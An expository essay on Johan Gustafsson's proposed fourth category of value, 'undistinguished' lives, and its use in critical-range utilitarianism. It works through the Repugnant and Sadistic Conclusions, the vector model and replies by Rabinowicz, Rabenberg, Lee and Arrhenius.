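# Gustafsson's fourth category of absolute value in population axiology

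## The problem: repugnant and sadistic conclusions

Population axiology is the branch of value theory that ranks possible worlds that differ in who lives in them and how many people do. In *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value*, Johan E. Gustafsson (2020) argued that some lives are neither good, bad, nor neutral for the people who live them. He called these lives undistinguished and used them to build a form of utilitarianism that he thinks avoids two unwelcome results, the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion, which are hard to avoid together.

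The underlying questions are practical. Greaves's survey of the field, *Population axiology*, mentions whether to have another child, how to divide life-saving resources between the young (who may still have children) and the old, and how much to do about climate change, which may lower the number of people the Earth can support. Each of these choices affects who will ever live, and how many. The questions remain even if we reject utilitarianism, since almost any moral theory gives some role to how good outcomes are. Greaves also reports a series of impossibility theorems, which suggest that every answer will require giving up something plausible.

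In this literature, a population is the set of all the lives in a possible world. A life's personal value is how good or bad the whole life is for the person who lives it, and its well-being level is a number representing that value. A life's contributive value is the difference that adding it makes to the value of a population, other things being equal. Most of the dispute is about whether personal value and contributive value correspond.

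The numbers are an idealisation. Thornley (2022) spells out the assumptions in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*: different people's lives can be compared, and one gap in well-being can be twice as large as another. Adding the numbers also requires a fixed zero. Here 0 stands for a neutral life, one that any improvement would make good and any worsening would make bad.

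Two populations are incomparable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Thornley compares ten wonderful lives with a hundred very good ones. Suppose that neither population is better. If they were equally good, slightly improving the hundred lives would make that population better than the other. It doesn't seem to, so they weren't equally good.

### Adding up well-being

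Population A consists of ten very good lives, each at +100. Bad A consists of ten very bad lives, each at −100. Z consists of n lives, each at +1, where n can be arbitrarily large. A life at +1 is barely good for the person who lives it.

The simplest way to compare them is Total Utilitarianism, on which the population with the larger sum of well-being is better. A's sum is 1,000 and Z's is n, so Z is better once n exceeds 1,000. This means that 1,001 people with lives barely worth living are a better population than ten people with wonderful lives. The same problem arises however large A is. Derek Parfit, who made it famous, stated it for at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life. If those ten billion are at +100, a trillion and one lives at +1 are better.

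The Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that any population of very good lives is worse than some larger population of lives barely worth living. "Barely worth living" may mean barely good or barely not bad. If 0 is the only level between good and bad lives, the difference hardly matters, because a life just above 0 is both barely good and barely not bad.

Some philosophers accept the conclusion. Thornley lists Hudson, Tännsjö and Huemer among the defenders of the total view. J. M. E. McTaggart, who called a similar conclusion repugnant long before Parfit, thought it might be both rightly repugnant and true.

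An obvious way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is to rank populations by average well-being. Lives at +1 average 1 however many there are, so A still ranks above Z. But adding one person at −100 to A lowers the average from 100 to about 82, while adding ten people at +1 lowers it to 50.5. Averaging therefore ranks adding one miserable person above adding ten people whose lives are good for them. Greaves calls this sort of result the Sadistic Conclusion. Gustafsson uses a closely related conclusion about whole populations, that any population of bad lives is better than some population of good lives.

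### Subtracting a critical level

In 1984 the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed a different repair, whose history Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, recount. Keep the adding up, but first subtract a fixed number, the critical level, from each life's well-being. With w as the critical level, the formula is

value of X = sum, over every life in X, of (well-being level − w)

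At w = 0, this view is Total Utilitarianism. When w is above 0, adding a life with positive welfare improves the outcome only if that welfare exceeds w. If w = 10, each life in A contributes 90, for a total of 900. Each life in Z contributes 1 − 10 = −9, so Z's value is −9n, which falls as n grows and is always below A's.

Bad A's ten lives at −100 contribute −110 each, for a total of −1,100. Z totals −1,098 with 122 lives, which is slightly better than Bad A, but −1,107 with 123 lives, which is worse. So ten people in misery are a better population than 123 people whose lives are all good for them. The same problem arises when the bad population is much worse. A million lives at −100 total −110 million, and 12.3 million lives at +1 are worse still. This is Gustafsson's version of the Sadistic Conclusion.

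No choice of w avoids both results. If w is 0 or lower, every life at +1 adds to the sum, and enough of them outweigh A. If w is above 0, lives between 0 and w are good for the people who live them but lower the sum, and enough of them are worse than Bad A. A critical level only slightly above 0 leads to both results. At w = 0.5, for example, it takes 1,991 lives at +1 to outweigh A, while each life at +0.4 lowers the sum.

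Greaves treats the dilemma as one of degree. With w at 10, A is worse than 901 lives at +11, and how hard that is to accept depends on how good a life at +11 is. Raising w until lives just above it look comfortably good means that better and better lives fall below it. At w = 50, for example, 151 lives at +40 are worse than Bad A. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, describes the choice as between a sadistic Scylla and a repugnant Charybdis.

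Both conclusions also have mirror images. The Mirrored Repugnant Conclusion is that any population of very bad lives is better than some population of barely bad ones. The Mirrored Sadistic Conclusion is that any population of good lives is worse than some population of bad ones. Every critical level leads to at least one of these mirrored conclusions.

### A range in place of a level

In 1992 John Broome objected that a single critical level is difficult to identify and justify. According to Bossert and colleagues, Blackorby and Donaldson replied by replacing the single level with an interval of levels. Gustafsson works with one version of this idea, called Critical-Range Utilitarianism. One calculates the critical-level sums of X and Y for every critical level w in the range. If either has the higher sum at every level, it is better. If the sums are equal at every level, X and Y are equally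 good. Otherwise, they are incomparable.

The range does not affect how populations of the same size compare, because w is subtracted the same number of times for each. For example, A is better than Bad A whatever the range. The choice of w can change the ranking only when the populations differ in size.

The view Gustafsson calls Standard Critical-Range Utilitarianism has a range that includes the neutral level, some good levels and some bad levels. If the range runs from −10 to +10, the sums for the three populations are as follows.

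| Critical level w | A | Bad A | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1,100 | −900 | 11n |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | n |
| +10 | 900 | −1,100 | −9n |

At w = +10, A has a higher sum than Z however large n gets, so Z is never better than A and the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow. The Sadistic Conclusion does not follow either, because at w = −10 Z has a higher sum than Bad A however large n gets, so Bad A is never better than Z. The negative half of the range blocks the Mirrored Repugnant Conclusion. With a range from 0 to +10, for instance, 1,001 lives at −1 would be worse than Bad A. The Mirrored Sadistic Conclusion fails with or without the negative half, because at w = 0 a population of good lives always has a higher sum than a population of bad ones.

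Incomparability replaces the unwanted rankings. When n is 101 or more, Z is ahead of A at one end of the range and behind at the other, so neither is better. When n is 100, the two tie at w = −10 and A leads at every other level. Whether A is then better depends on whether "better" requires a strict lead at every level in the range, or only a lead at some levels and no deficit at any. Bossert and colleagues show that these are different theories, though much of the literature has treated them as one. Gustafsson's definition requires a strict lead at every level, so on his version A and Z are already incomparable when n is 100.

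The comparison with Bad A is harder to accept. When n is at least 123, Z has a lower value than Bad A at w = +10 (−1,107 against −1,100 at n = 123) but a higher value at w = −10, so the two are incomparable. A population of 123 people whose lives are all good for them is therefore not better than a population of ten people in misery. Because lives at +1 count as good here, this is what Gustafsson calls the Weak Sadistic Conclusion: any population of bad lives is not worse than some population of good lives.

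This conclusion is weaker than the original, since someone who accepts it doesn't have to say that Bad A is better. But a population made up entirely of good lives seems better than one made up entirely of bad lives, whatever their sizes. The problem also arises for lives that are more than barely good. If everyone in Z is raised to +5, Z is again incomparable with Bad A when it has at least 221 lives. The same is true of a large enough population at any good level below +10. Shrinking the range to exclude those levels would bring back the Repugnant Conclusion.

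### What is good for a person and what makes a population better

Gustafsson credits Rabinowicz with the diagnosis that the problem arises because the range theory, like the critical-level theory before it, violates a principle Gustafsson calls the Equivalence of Personal and Contributive Value. According to this principle, other things being equal, adding a life makes a population better if and only if the life is good for the person who lives it, makes it worse if and only if the life is bad for that person, and leaves its value unchanged if and only if the life is neutral for that person.

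Total Utilitarianism satisfies this. A life at +1 adds 1 and a life at −1 subtracts 1, so a population of good lives always has a higher sum than a population of bad ones, and the theory avoids sadistic conclusions. If we subtract 10 from every life, a life at +1 is good for the person but makes the population worse. With the range from −10 to +10, adding that life makes the population neither better nor worse, even though it is good for the person. Thornley traces the full-strength Sadistic Conclusion to the same gap between what is good for a person and what is good for the population. If a life can be good for someone and still make the population worse, enough such lives will make a population worse than any given alternative.

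Some people will not mind giving up the principle. A range was attractive partly because it made sense of a thought that Rabinowicz traces back to Jan Narveson, that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. Anyone drawn to that thought should expect that adding a good life can leave the world no better. Rabinowicz defended a range theory on these grounds in 2009, though he granted that its verdicts about bad lives and modestly good ones might seem implausible. He is more troubled by the gap in *Getting Personal* (2022), where he says that it conflicts with a main tenet of welfarism, the view that ties the value of a world to how well people's lives go.

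Gustafsson has another reason for wanting to restore the principle. If adding someone's life makes the world better, the straightforward explanation is that the life is good for that person. But if some lives are good for the people who live them without making the world better, that explanation is at best incomplete.

Returning to w = 0 would restore the principle, but it would also bring back the Repugnant Conclusion. If the range is kept, there are many levels at which an added life makes a population neither better nor worse. The equivalence requires that lives at all of those levels be neither good nor bad for the people who live them, but on the current scale this is true only at level 0. The open question is whether what is good for a person can be reunited with what makes a population better while keeping the range.

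## The case for a category beside good, bad and neutral

The usual view, the trichotomy thesis, is that everything that bears value is good, bad or neutral. A life that is neither good nor bad must then be neutral, and because only one well-being level can be neutral, the thesis rules out a range of levels at which lives are neither good nor bad.

Gustafsson (2023), in *The possibility of undistinguishedness*, argues that if incomparability is possible, then the trichotomy thesis, which says that everything that bears value is good, bad or neutral, is false. He calls something undistinguished if and only if it bears value but is not good, bad or neutral. The requirement that it bear value excludes things that have no place in value comparisons.

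Gustafsson was not the first to propose something like this. The Stoics recognised things that are neither good nor bad but still differ in value, and Erik Carlson and Nicolas Espinoza had both suggested an absolute counterpart of incomparability.

### From incomparability to a fourth category

Three principles connect the neutral to the rest of the value scale. Take any neutral thing, x, and compare some other thing, y, with it. Then

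- y is good exactly when it is better than x,
- y is bad exactly when it is worse, and
- y is neutral exactly when the two are equally good.

They rest on the idea that neutral things are at the zero point of value, good things are above it, bad things are below it, and any two neutral things are equal in value.

If x is neutral, the undistinguished things are exactly the bearers of value that are incomparable with x. Suppose y bears value and is incomparable with x. If y were good, it would be better than x. If it were bad, it would be worse than x, and if it were neutral, the two would be equally good. Incomparability rules out all three, so y is undistinguished. Conversely, suppose y is undistinguished. If it were better than x, worse than x or equally good, it would be good, bad or neutral, respectively, so it must be incomparable with x.

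This explains how one undistinguished life can be better than another. Suppose that all levels from −10 to +10 are undistinguished. A life at +5 is better than a life at −5, and both are incomparable with anything neutral. There is no inconsistency here, because incomparability usually survives small improvements. Two neutral levels, by contrast, would have to be equally good. If they were distinct levels, a life at one would be better than a life at the other, which is a contradiction. (The number 0 can stay on the scale, but it now marks only the middle of the range and no longer a neutral life.)

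One might object that this definition describes undistinguished things only by what they are not. Gustafsson replies that incomparability is defined negatively too. Goodness corresponds to betterness, badness to worseness and neutrality to equality, so it is fitting for the category corresponding to incomparability to have a negative definition as well. He adds that his argument doesn't rule out a positive account, and he offers a two-dimensional picture of value to make the category less mysterious. The reply is fair, but it will reassure only people who are already comfortable with incomparability.

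The case for a fourth category depends on incomparability being possible. If every value bearer were better than, worse than or equally good as some neutral thing, the three principles would make each of them good, bad or neutral, and the fourth category would be empty. Supporters of a critical range already accept incomparability between populations, so this adds little to their commitments. Others will want evidence, which is usually a small-improvement case like Thornley's comparison of ten wonderful lives with a hundred very good ones. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens 2025) derives the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal an incomplete ranking, so this evidence also depends on assumptions.

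### The argument from two dimensions

The 2023 argument starts with two dimensions of value that apply to the same things but have no common measure. For example, humour and suspense might be two such dimensions for films, and we might be able to score a film on each. Gustafsson also assumes that a film has an overall value.

Next, Gustafsson assumes that something is neutral overall. A film that scores 0 for both humour and suspense should qualify. Because the two dimensions are incommensurable, some gain in humour combined with some loss of suspense should produce a film, say with +3 for humour and −2 for suspense, that is incomparable with the neutral one. Gustafsson needs only one such trade to have this result, and he doesn't claim that all of them do.

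By the three principles, the funnier film is not good, bad or neutral. But we can assess it on both dimensions, and on both it beats a film that scores 0 and −4, so it should be better overall than that film. Since it is better than something, it bears value. It is therefore undistinguished.

A critic might deny that overall value exists. Gustafsson answers that the argument works just as well with any kind of value that depends on other kinds. This matters for population ethics, where the relevant value is how good a life is for one person.

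Carlson had offered a similar argument, which starts with a beautiful object and an ugly one whose ugliness exactly counterbalances the first one's beauty, so that the two together are neutral. If we replace the beautiful object with a pleasant experience incomparable with it, the new combination seems undistinguished. Gustafsson worries that a whole made from an ugly object and a pleasant experience might be neither ugly nor pleasant, and might not bear value at all. His own argument avoids this problem because it doesn't replace parts of wholes.

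The argument shows that the category is possible, but not that any lives belong to it. If pleasure and achievement were incommensurable parts of a good life, for example, some lives would be incomparable with others. But the well-being scale behind the critical range ranks every pair of lives. To show that the lives in that range are undistinguished, Gustafsson needs a further reason to think that lives that are all comparable with one another are incomparable with anything neutral.

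### Middling days and vague words

Gustafsson also gives two everyday examples. Some days are neither good nor bad, and such a day would plausibly still have been neither if it had been slightly better or slightly worse. If so, it wasn't neutral. Many films are also neither good nor bad, although some of them are slightly better than others. They can't all be neutral, because neutral things are equally good.

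These examples may show only that "good" is vague, a possibility the 2023 paper does not discuss. Adding one hair never seems to stop a man from being bald, though adding enough hairs does. We might be just as reluctant to say that a slight improvement turns a middling day into a good one, even if exactly one level of quality is neutral.

Gustafsson could respond by making the improvement larger. A thoroughly middling day could go noticeably better and still clearly not be a good day, just as someone of medium height could grow two centimetres and still clearly be of medium height. Gustafsson himself makes the comparison with height, pointing out that people across a range of heights are neither tall nor short.

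But the comparison also suggests a more serious problem. A person can have a height above zero without being tall. Similarly, a "good film" may be one that is well above some ordinary standard for films. If so, a middling film could have positive value without being a good film. Since the three principles are about positive value, the examples support the fourth category only if "good" means "having positive value" in them. In ordinary talk about days and films, it often doesn't seem to mean that.

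In a related argument, Chrisoula Andreou assumes that one thing can be better than another although neither is good or bad. Gustafsson objects that it is unclear why we should grant this without further argument. His objection is awkward because his own film example relies on the same assumption.

A remark by Rabenberg (2024), in *No Outcome Is Good, Bad, or Evaluatively Neutral for Anyone*, suggests how to tell the fourth category apart from vagueness. If Albert is bald and Ben is a borderline case, then Albert is balder than Ben. Similarly, something good for you is better for you than something borderline good for you. An undistinguished thing, however, need not be worse than every good thing, since it may be incomparable with some of them. Lining up films from worst to best can't reveal this difference, so the case for the fourth category depends mostly on the argument from two dimensions.

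Someone could resist even that argument by insisting that the funnier film is either better or worse than the neutral one, but that it is indeterminate which. One could take a similar view of lives. Bykvist (2007), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral*, says that it is plausibly vague which level of life is neutral for people. There could then be a single neutral level whose exact position is indeterminate, which would explain much of our hesitation about middling lives without a fourth category.

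### Incomparable values and complete preferences

In his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson also argues that rational preferences are complete, which means that for any two prospects, you either prefer one or are indifferent between them. This requirement seems to conflict with incomparability.

Suppose you have no preference between an apple and an orange but aren't indifferent either, so you still wouldn't prefer the orange if the apple cost a cent. You might swap the apple for the orange, then pay a cent to swap back, and so pay for something you could have kept for free. You could avoid this by cautiously refusing the first swap, so Gustafsson constructs a longer series of offers in which a cautious person with incomplete preferences is rationally required to pay. *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on several further assumptions to get this result. *There are no coherence theorems*,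 an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that money-pump arguments depend on a crucial assumption that is likely false.

Completeness does not outright contradict the fourth category. It is a requirement on a person's preferences, which Gustafsson understands as dispositions to rank things when comparing them, whereas incomparability is a relation between the values of things. Even if rationality requires everyone to rank two populations, neither might be better than the other.

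The two views are in tension if preferences ought to follow value. Someone who preferred one population to another only when it was better would have incomplete preferences, and so would be irrational according to the book's argument. They could fill the gaps by picking one critical level from the range and always preferring the population with the higher sum at that level. This would never contradict the range theory's rankings. But they would then choose exactly as a critical-level utilitarian does, which would defeat much of the point of having a range.

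### Rabenberg's more radical proposal

Gustafsson keeps the three familiar categories and adds another. Rabenberg argues that nothing belongs to the familiar three, at least where value for a person is concerned. His starting point is parity, Ruth Chang's name for a relation between two things that are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good. He asks us to consider four outcomes:

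- A is 100 hours of unconsciousness.
- A+ is the same, except that the last minute is moderately pleasant.
- A− is the same as A, except that the last minute is moderately painful.
- B is 100 hours of intense pain and intense pleasure in a complex mixture.

If the details are filled in suitably, A and B are on a par for you. One minute of moderate pleasure or pain shouldn't change that, so A+ and A− are also on a par with B. Rabenberg argues that anything on a par with something good for you is also good for you. If A+ were good for you, B would be too, and so would A−. But A− is slightly worse than mere unconsciousness and surely isn't good for you, so A+ isn't either. If an extra minute of pleasure doesn't make an outcome good for you, it is doubtful that any outcome is good for you. Parallel arguments lead to the conclusion that no outcome is bad or neutral for anyone.

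The fourth category offers a possible solution. If B is undistinguished, A+ could be good for you and on a par with B without B being good. Rabenberg considers this reply and says its drawback is that we must deny that something good for you is always better for you than anything comparable with it that isn't good for you.

Rabenberg's principle seems less of a problem for Gustafsson than it first looks. He classes parity as a form of incomparability, so he can accept the principle if "comparable" is used in his sense, which excludes parity. He has to deny only its extension to things on a par, and anyone attracted to a fourth category already has reason to deny that.

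Rabenberg thinks that little of importance would be lost on his view, because outcomes would still be better or worse for people than other outcomes. Population axiology may be an exception. If no life is good, bad or neutral for anyone, the equivalence of personal and contributive value implies that adding a life never makes a population better or worse, however happy or miserable the life is. The sadistic conclusions could also no longer be stated in their usual form. One could try to restate all this in comparative terms, but it is a lot to give up if classifying B as undistinguished would be enough.

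### Is any life neutral?

The theory in Gustafsson's 2020 paper assumes at first that all lives are comparable with one another. Given the three principles, a single neutral life would then make every other life good, bad or neutral, and no life would be undistinguished. Slight changes to the neutral life would presumably also produce good lives that are only barely better than some bad ones, which would bring back the Repugnant Conclusion. So there must be no neutral lives at all. (There can still be neutral things of other kinds, which is all that the argument from two dimensions requires.)

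The most natural candidate for a neutral life is one that is neutral at every moment. John Broome proposes that a moment is neutral for you if a life that ended just before it would be exactly as good for you as one that ended just after it. Bykvist builds on this by defining a life as good for someone if it is better than a constantly neutral life, bad if it is worse, and neutral if it is equally good. Any life comparable with a constantly neutral one is therefore good, bad or neutral.

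Gustafsson argues that a life can be undistinguished even if each of its moments is neutral, because being alive at some time or other is itself a component of a life and is undistinguished for the person. This component doesn't belong to any particular moment, so extending a life doesn't add more of it. Every life includes it, so it makes no difference to how lives compare, but it does affect whether a life is good or bad. If the undistinguished range runs from −10 to +10, being alive outweighs up to 10 units of goodness or badness from the moments of a life. A constantly neutral life is therefore undistinguished, and so is a life at +5.

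Another candidate for a neutral life is one with no good or bad components. Gustaf Arrhenius argues that such a life must be neutral, since it is hard to believe that a life could be bad for someone without containing anything bad, or good without containing anything good. Gustafsson accepts both claims but points out that, once the trichotomy thesis is in doubt, the life could be either neutral or undistinguished. We could exclude the second possibility by specifying that the life has no undistinguished components either. But if being alive is such a component, no possible life meets that description.

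Philosophers have also proposed that a neutral life is one exactly as good for the person as never existing. The standard objection, which Broome and Bykvist both accept, is that this comparison makes no sense because a person who never exists has no level of well-being, not even zero. Gustafsson adds that even if the comparison made sense, there might still be no neutral lives, because every life could be either better than, worse than or incomparable with never existing.

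A vanishingly short life seems a more promising example of a neutral life, since its moments contribute almost nothing. But the contribution of being alive itself doesn't shrink as the life gets shorter. Gustafsson suggests that such a life might be undistinguished, or even bad because it is too short.

Much of this defence rests on the claim that being alive is an undistinguished component of a life, and the evidence for that claim is thin. Comparing lives can't provide any, because this component makes no difference to how they compare. Gustafsson shows that Arrhenius's argument presupposes the trichotomy thesis, which is a good reply to someone who claims to have proved that neutral lives exist, but it isn't a reason to think that being alive is undistinguished. Someone who finds it obvious that an empty life is neutral can accept the fourth category for films and still reject it for lives.

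### Could life itself be undistinguished?

In *The Neutrality of Life*, Lee argues that being alive adds nothing to the value of a life. He rejects the view, which he attributes to Thomas Nagel, that life itself is good and can make a life worth living even when the bad things in it outweigh the good.

Lee argues that if the value of life itself grows steadily with its length, then an endless life of neutral grey experiences is better than an excellent life of normal length. If every life instead receives the same fixed bonus, the bonus must be large enough to make a mildly bad life of 73 years worth living. But then a life with almost all of that badness concentrated in a single minute, about 38 million times as bad as the average minute of the original life, would also be worth living. Lee finds similar problems with an intermediate view, on which the bonus grows with length towards an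 upper limit.

Lee concludes by elimination that life itself is neutral, after rejecting outright the view that it is bad. Like Arrhenius's argument, this leaves out the possibility that life itself is undistinguished. Lee considers a related idea, though, that the value of life itself is incommensurable with the value of what a life contains. He grants that this would defeat his argument, but says it would also defeat the intuition that some bad lives are worth living, which was the original reason for thinking life itself good. Gustafsson doesn't rely on that intuition, so defeating it wouldn't weaken his view.

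Lee's endless grey life isn't a problem for Gustafsson either. The undistinguished component is the same for every life, regardless of its length, so the grey life stays at 0 and the excellent life remains better.

The minute of agony is more troubling. If the undistinguished range runs from −10 to +10, a 73-year life whose moments add up to −9 falls within it. If the total determines the well-being level, a life consisting of one minute of horrendous suffering with the same total is also at −9, so it is not bad for the person who lives it. That is easier to accept than Lee's result, since nobody has to say that the life is good or worth living. But it is still hard to believe, and Gustafsson can't simply narrow the range, because he needs a wide gap between the worst good lives and the best bad ones to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

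## What the theory says about populations

Undistinguished Critical-Range Utilitarianism keeps the critical range and the method of comparing populations. It classifies lives above the range as good for the people who live them, lives below it as bad, and lives within it as undistinguished.

With the same range, the theory ranks populations exactly as Standard Critical-Range Utilitarianism does and differs only in how it classifies lives. For example, 123 lives at +1 are still incomparable with Bad A, the population of ten people in misery, if the range runs from −10 to +10. The standard version classifies lives at +1 as good, which makes this result weakly sadistic. This theory classifies them as undistinguished, so the comparison no longer involves a population of good lives. Good lives are all above +10, so at every level in the range, each good life adds to the sum and each bad life subtracts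 from it. Any population of good lives is therefore better than any population of bad ones, and adding a life makes a population better exactly when the life is good for the person.

The improvement comes entirely from relabelling, because the theory ranks populations the same way as the standard version. Someone who thinks that a life at +1 is good for the person who lives it will find the comparison with Bad A as hard to accept as before, and the ranking can't show that they are wrong. The fourth category therefore needs independent support, which depends heavily on the claim that being alive is an undistinguished component of every life.

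### Adding up vectors

Gustafsson explains the range with a two-dimensional picture of value. One dimension is goodness, with badness as its negative part, and the other is undistinguishedness. The neutral point is zero on both. One thing is better than another if it is higher in goodness by more than the two differ in undistinguishedness. Two things are equally good only if they are at the same point. In all other cases, they are incomparable.

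If the range runs from −10 to +10, every life has 10 units of undistinguishedness, and a life at level g is the vector (10, g). Compared with the neutral point (0, 0), the life is good if g is above 10, bad if g is below −10, and undistinguished otherwise. Since this amount of undistinguishedness is the same for any two lives, the one with more goodness is always better.

The value of a population is the sum of its members' vectors. Population X is better than population Y if and only if

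goodness of X − goodness of Y > 10 × (difference in the number of lives)

This test is equivalent to the earlier one because the critical level least favourable to X is always at one end of the range. If X ranks above the other population at both ends, it also ranks above it at every level in between.

Population A, with ten lives at +100, is the vector (100, 1,000). A population of n lives at −9 is the vector (10n, −9n). A's lead in goodness is 1,000 + 9n. Once n is at least 10, the difference in undistinguishedness is 10n − 100, which equals A's lead when n reaches 1,100. From that point on, the populations are incomparable. The population at −9 never becomes better than A, because adding more lives at −9 lowers its total goodness.

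A population of n lives at +11 adds up to (10n, 11n). Its second coordinate exceeds A's by 11n − 1,000, and its first exceeds A's by 10n − 100. The first of these differences is larger when n is above 900.

| Level of each of the n lives | A is better | Incomparable | A is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | up to 1,099 lives | from 1,100 | never |
| +1 | up to 99 lives | from 100 | never |
| +11 | up to 52 lives | 53 to 900 | from 901 |

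The vectors also extend the theory to risky choices, where standard expected-utility theory is no help because it rules out incomparability. We multiply each possible population's vector by its probability and add the results. A fair coin flip between A and Bad A gives (100, 0), the same vector as ten lives at 0 for certain.

With exactly 1,100 lives at −9, the two sums are equal at w = −10, so the verdict again depends on how we define "better". Under Gustafsson's strict definition, the populations are incomparable. The alternative definition starts from "at least as good" and so allows ties at some levels. Under that definition, A is better, and incomparability begins at 1,101 lives. Bossert and colleagues prove that including or excluding the range's endpoints makes no difference under the alternative definition. Either way, adding a life at +10 makes a population better.

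Gustafsson uses the strict definition in 2020 and the alternative in a later paper. With the alternative, a range that includes +10 causes a small problem. A life at +10 is undistinguished, yet adding it makes the population better, which violates the equivalence of personal and contributive value. Leaving both endpoints out of the range solves this, because a life at +10 then counts as good. Bossert and colleagues also favour leaving them out, but they argue that if adding a life at some level makes a population neither better nor worse, the same should be true of lives at very close levels.

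### What remains of the Repugnant Conclusion

The theory avoids the version of the Repugnant Conclusion about lives that are barely not bad, such as those at −9, because no number of them is better than A. But it entails the version about barely good lives, because 901 lives at +11 are better than A.

Gustafsson accepts this and argues that the barely-good version isn't repugnant if the range is wide enough. A life at +11 is barely good, but it is more than 21 units better than any bad life. In the original conclusion, a small misfortune could have made each life in Z bad.

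How much this helps depends on the width of the range. With a range from −50 to +50, it takes 501 lives at +51 to outweigh A, which hardly seems repugnant. But a life at −49, about halfway to the misery of Bad A, would not be bad for the person who lives it. A narrower range makes it easier to believe that lives within it are not bad, but harder to accept that enough barely good lives outweigh A.

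The theory also entails what Gustafsson calls the Weak Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very good lives, there is some population of lives that are barely not bad such that the first is not at least as good as the second. If the first population is ten billion people at +100, the second needs 1.1 trillion people at −9. The larger population is then neither better nor worse than the smaller one.

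Gustafsson's defence begins with the value of each population as a whole. A is very good. The huge population at −9 is very undistinguished, meaning that its value is far from good, bad and neutral. A good thing need not be at least as good as a thing that isn't good, though this may seem strange. A slight improvement to a neutral thing makes it good, but it may still be incomparable with an undistinguished thing. So if x is good and y is undistinguished, we can infer only that x is better than y or incomparable with it.

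The example shows that the conclusion is coherent, but it involves something only slightly good, whereas the Weak Repugnant Conclusion is about populations as good as we like. To get from the example to that conclusion, we also have to accept that undistinguishedness grows without limit as more people are added, until it can match any amount of goodness. Many people will find that assumption hard to believe, and the example doesn't support it.

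### Rabinowicz's parallel theory

Rabinowicz suggested a very similar theory at the end of his 2009 paper. On this theory, there may be a range of lives that are neither better nor worse for a person than never existing, and these may be the same lives whose addition makes the world neither better nor worse. He saw that this would remove the sadistic results for good lives. In a footnote, he conceded that any number of bad lives would still be incomparable with some larger number of lives in the range.

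Because he defines the range by comparison with non-existence, he has to answer the objection that such comparisons make no sense. He replies that one state is better for someone than another if we ought to prefer it for that person's sake, even if the person has no level of well-being in one of them, and that there is nothing odd about wishing, for someone's sake, that they had never been born. Gustafsson can avoid this dispute, but only by relying on the undistinguished component of life.

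Rabinowicz (2022), in *Personalized Neutral-Range Utilitarianism with Incommensurable Lives*, calls a life strictly neutral if it is exactly as good for the person as non-existence, and weakly neutral if it is incommensurable with non-existence. Weakly neutral lives play the same role as undistinguished ones, and some of them may be better than others. Gustafsson had noted that Rabinowicz's theory, unlike his own, allowed for neutral lives. Rabinowicz now argues that a framework with weakly neutral lives has no room for strictly neutral ones, which narrows this difference. He thinks it follows that barely good lives must be significantly better than any bad life, which makes the barely-good version of the Repugnant Conclusion much less repugnant.

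Rabinowicz agrees with Gustafsson up to this point, but he finds the weak conclusion much harder to accept. The weak conclusion is that, however wonderful a population is, some other population is no worse, even though everyone in it has a life that isn't good and is very close to being bad. Gustafsson thinks this is not very repugnant, whereas Rabinowicz treats it as an unsolved problem for his own theory. Since the two theories have the same structure here, his worry applies equally to Gustafsson's.

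### Which condition the theory gives up

An impossibility theorem in population ethics states that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of a set of conditions that each seem compelling. If the proof is valid, every theory has to reject at least one of the conditions, but the theorem doesn't determine which. Arrhenius (2000) proved such theorems in his doctoral thesis.

The reasoning behind them is easiest to follow in a paradox discussed by Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*. It uses two conditions:

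- Dominance Addition: making everyone in a population better off, while also adding lives with positive welfare, makes the population better.
- Inequality Aversion: for any group of best-off people, there is some number of worst-off people such that it would be better for everyone to be at a given level in between.

Population A has ten lives at +100. Raising them to +101 and adding ten lives at +95 is an improvement by Dominance Addition. Moving all twenty people to +99 is a further improvement, because it raises the total from 1,960 to 1,980 and removes the inequality. If "better than" is transitive, twenty lives at +99 are therefore better than ten at +100. Repeating these two moves, with smaller steps near the end, leads to an enormous population of lives with very low positive welfare that is better than A.

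To apply this to Gustafsson's theory, we need to know what "positive welfare" means. Arrhenius defines it as welfare above that of a neutral life, but there are no neutral lives on Gustafsson's theory.

If "positive" means good, the theory satisfies both conditions. Adding good lives always makes a population better, and the theory ranks populations of the same size by their totals, so spreading well-being evenly is better whenever it raises the total. The sequence can therefore continue down to lives just above +10, where it stops because the next lives to be added would be undistinguished. The theory does not meet the requirement to avoid the barely-good Repugnant Conclusion.

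If "positive" instead means not bad, the theory rejects Dominance Addition. If we raise A's ten lives to +101 and add one life at −9, goodness rises by 1 but undistinguishedness rises by 10. The new population is incomparable with A, although everyone in A is better off and the added life isn't bad.

The same analysis applies to a stronger theorem, which Arrhenius proved in *The very repugnant conclusion* (2003). Dominance Addition is one of its five conditions. Three others concern populations of the same size, and Gustafsson's theory satisfies them because it compares such populations by their totals. One of these three is that a population is better than another of the same size if it is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other. The fifth condition is avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a population of very good lives is worse than one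 that combines terrible lives with enough lives of very low positive welfare.

If "positive" means good, Gustafsson's theory also entails the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Adding 2,001 lives at +11 to the ten people in Bad A produces a population that is better than A. The added lives are far better than any bad life, but that is not much comfort when the ten people are still in misery. If "positive" means not bad, the theory avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion but again violates Dominance Addition. In *One more axiological impossibility theorem*, Arrhenius (2009) obtained a similar result from logically weaker assumptions. Gustafsson's theory does not escape these theorems, though his case for it does not require it to.

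Derek Parfit hoped to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by appealing to imprecision. He thought that two worlds could be imprecisely equally good. Since this relation isn't transitive, a chain of such comparisons needn't lead to that conclusion. In the sequence above, he would deny that twenty lives at +99 are better than the unequal population before them, because the slight loss in the quality of the best lives conflicts with the gains in equality and total well-being.

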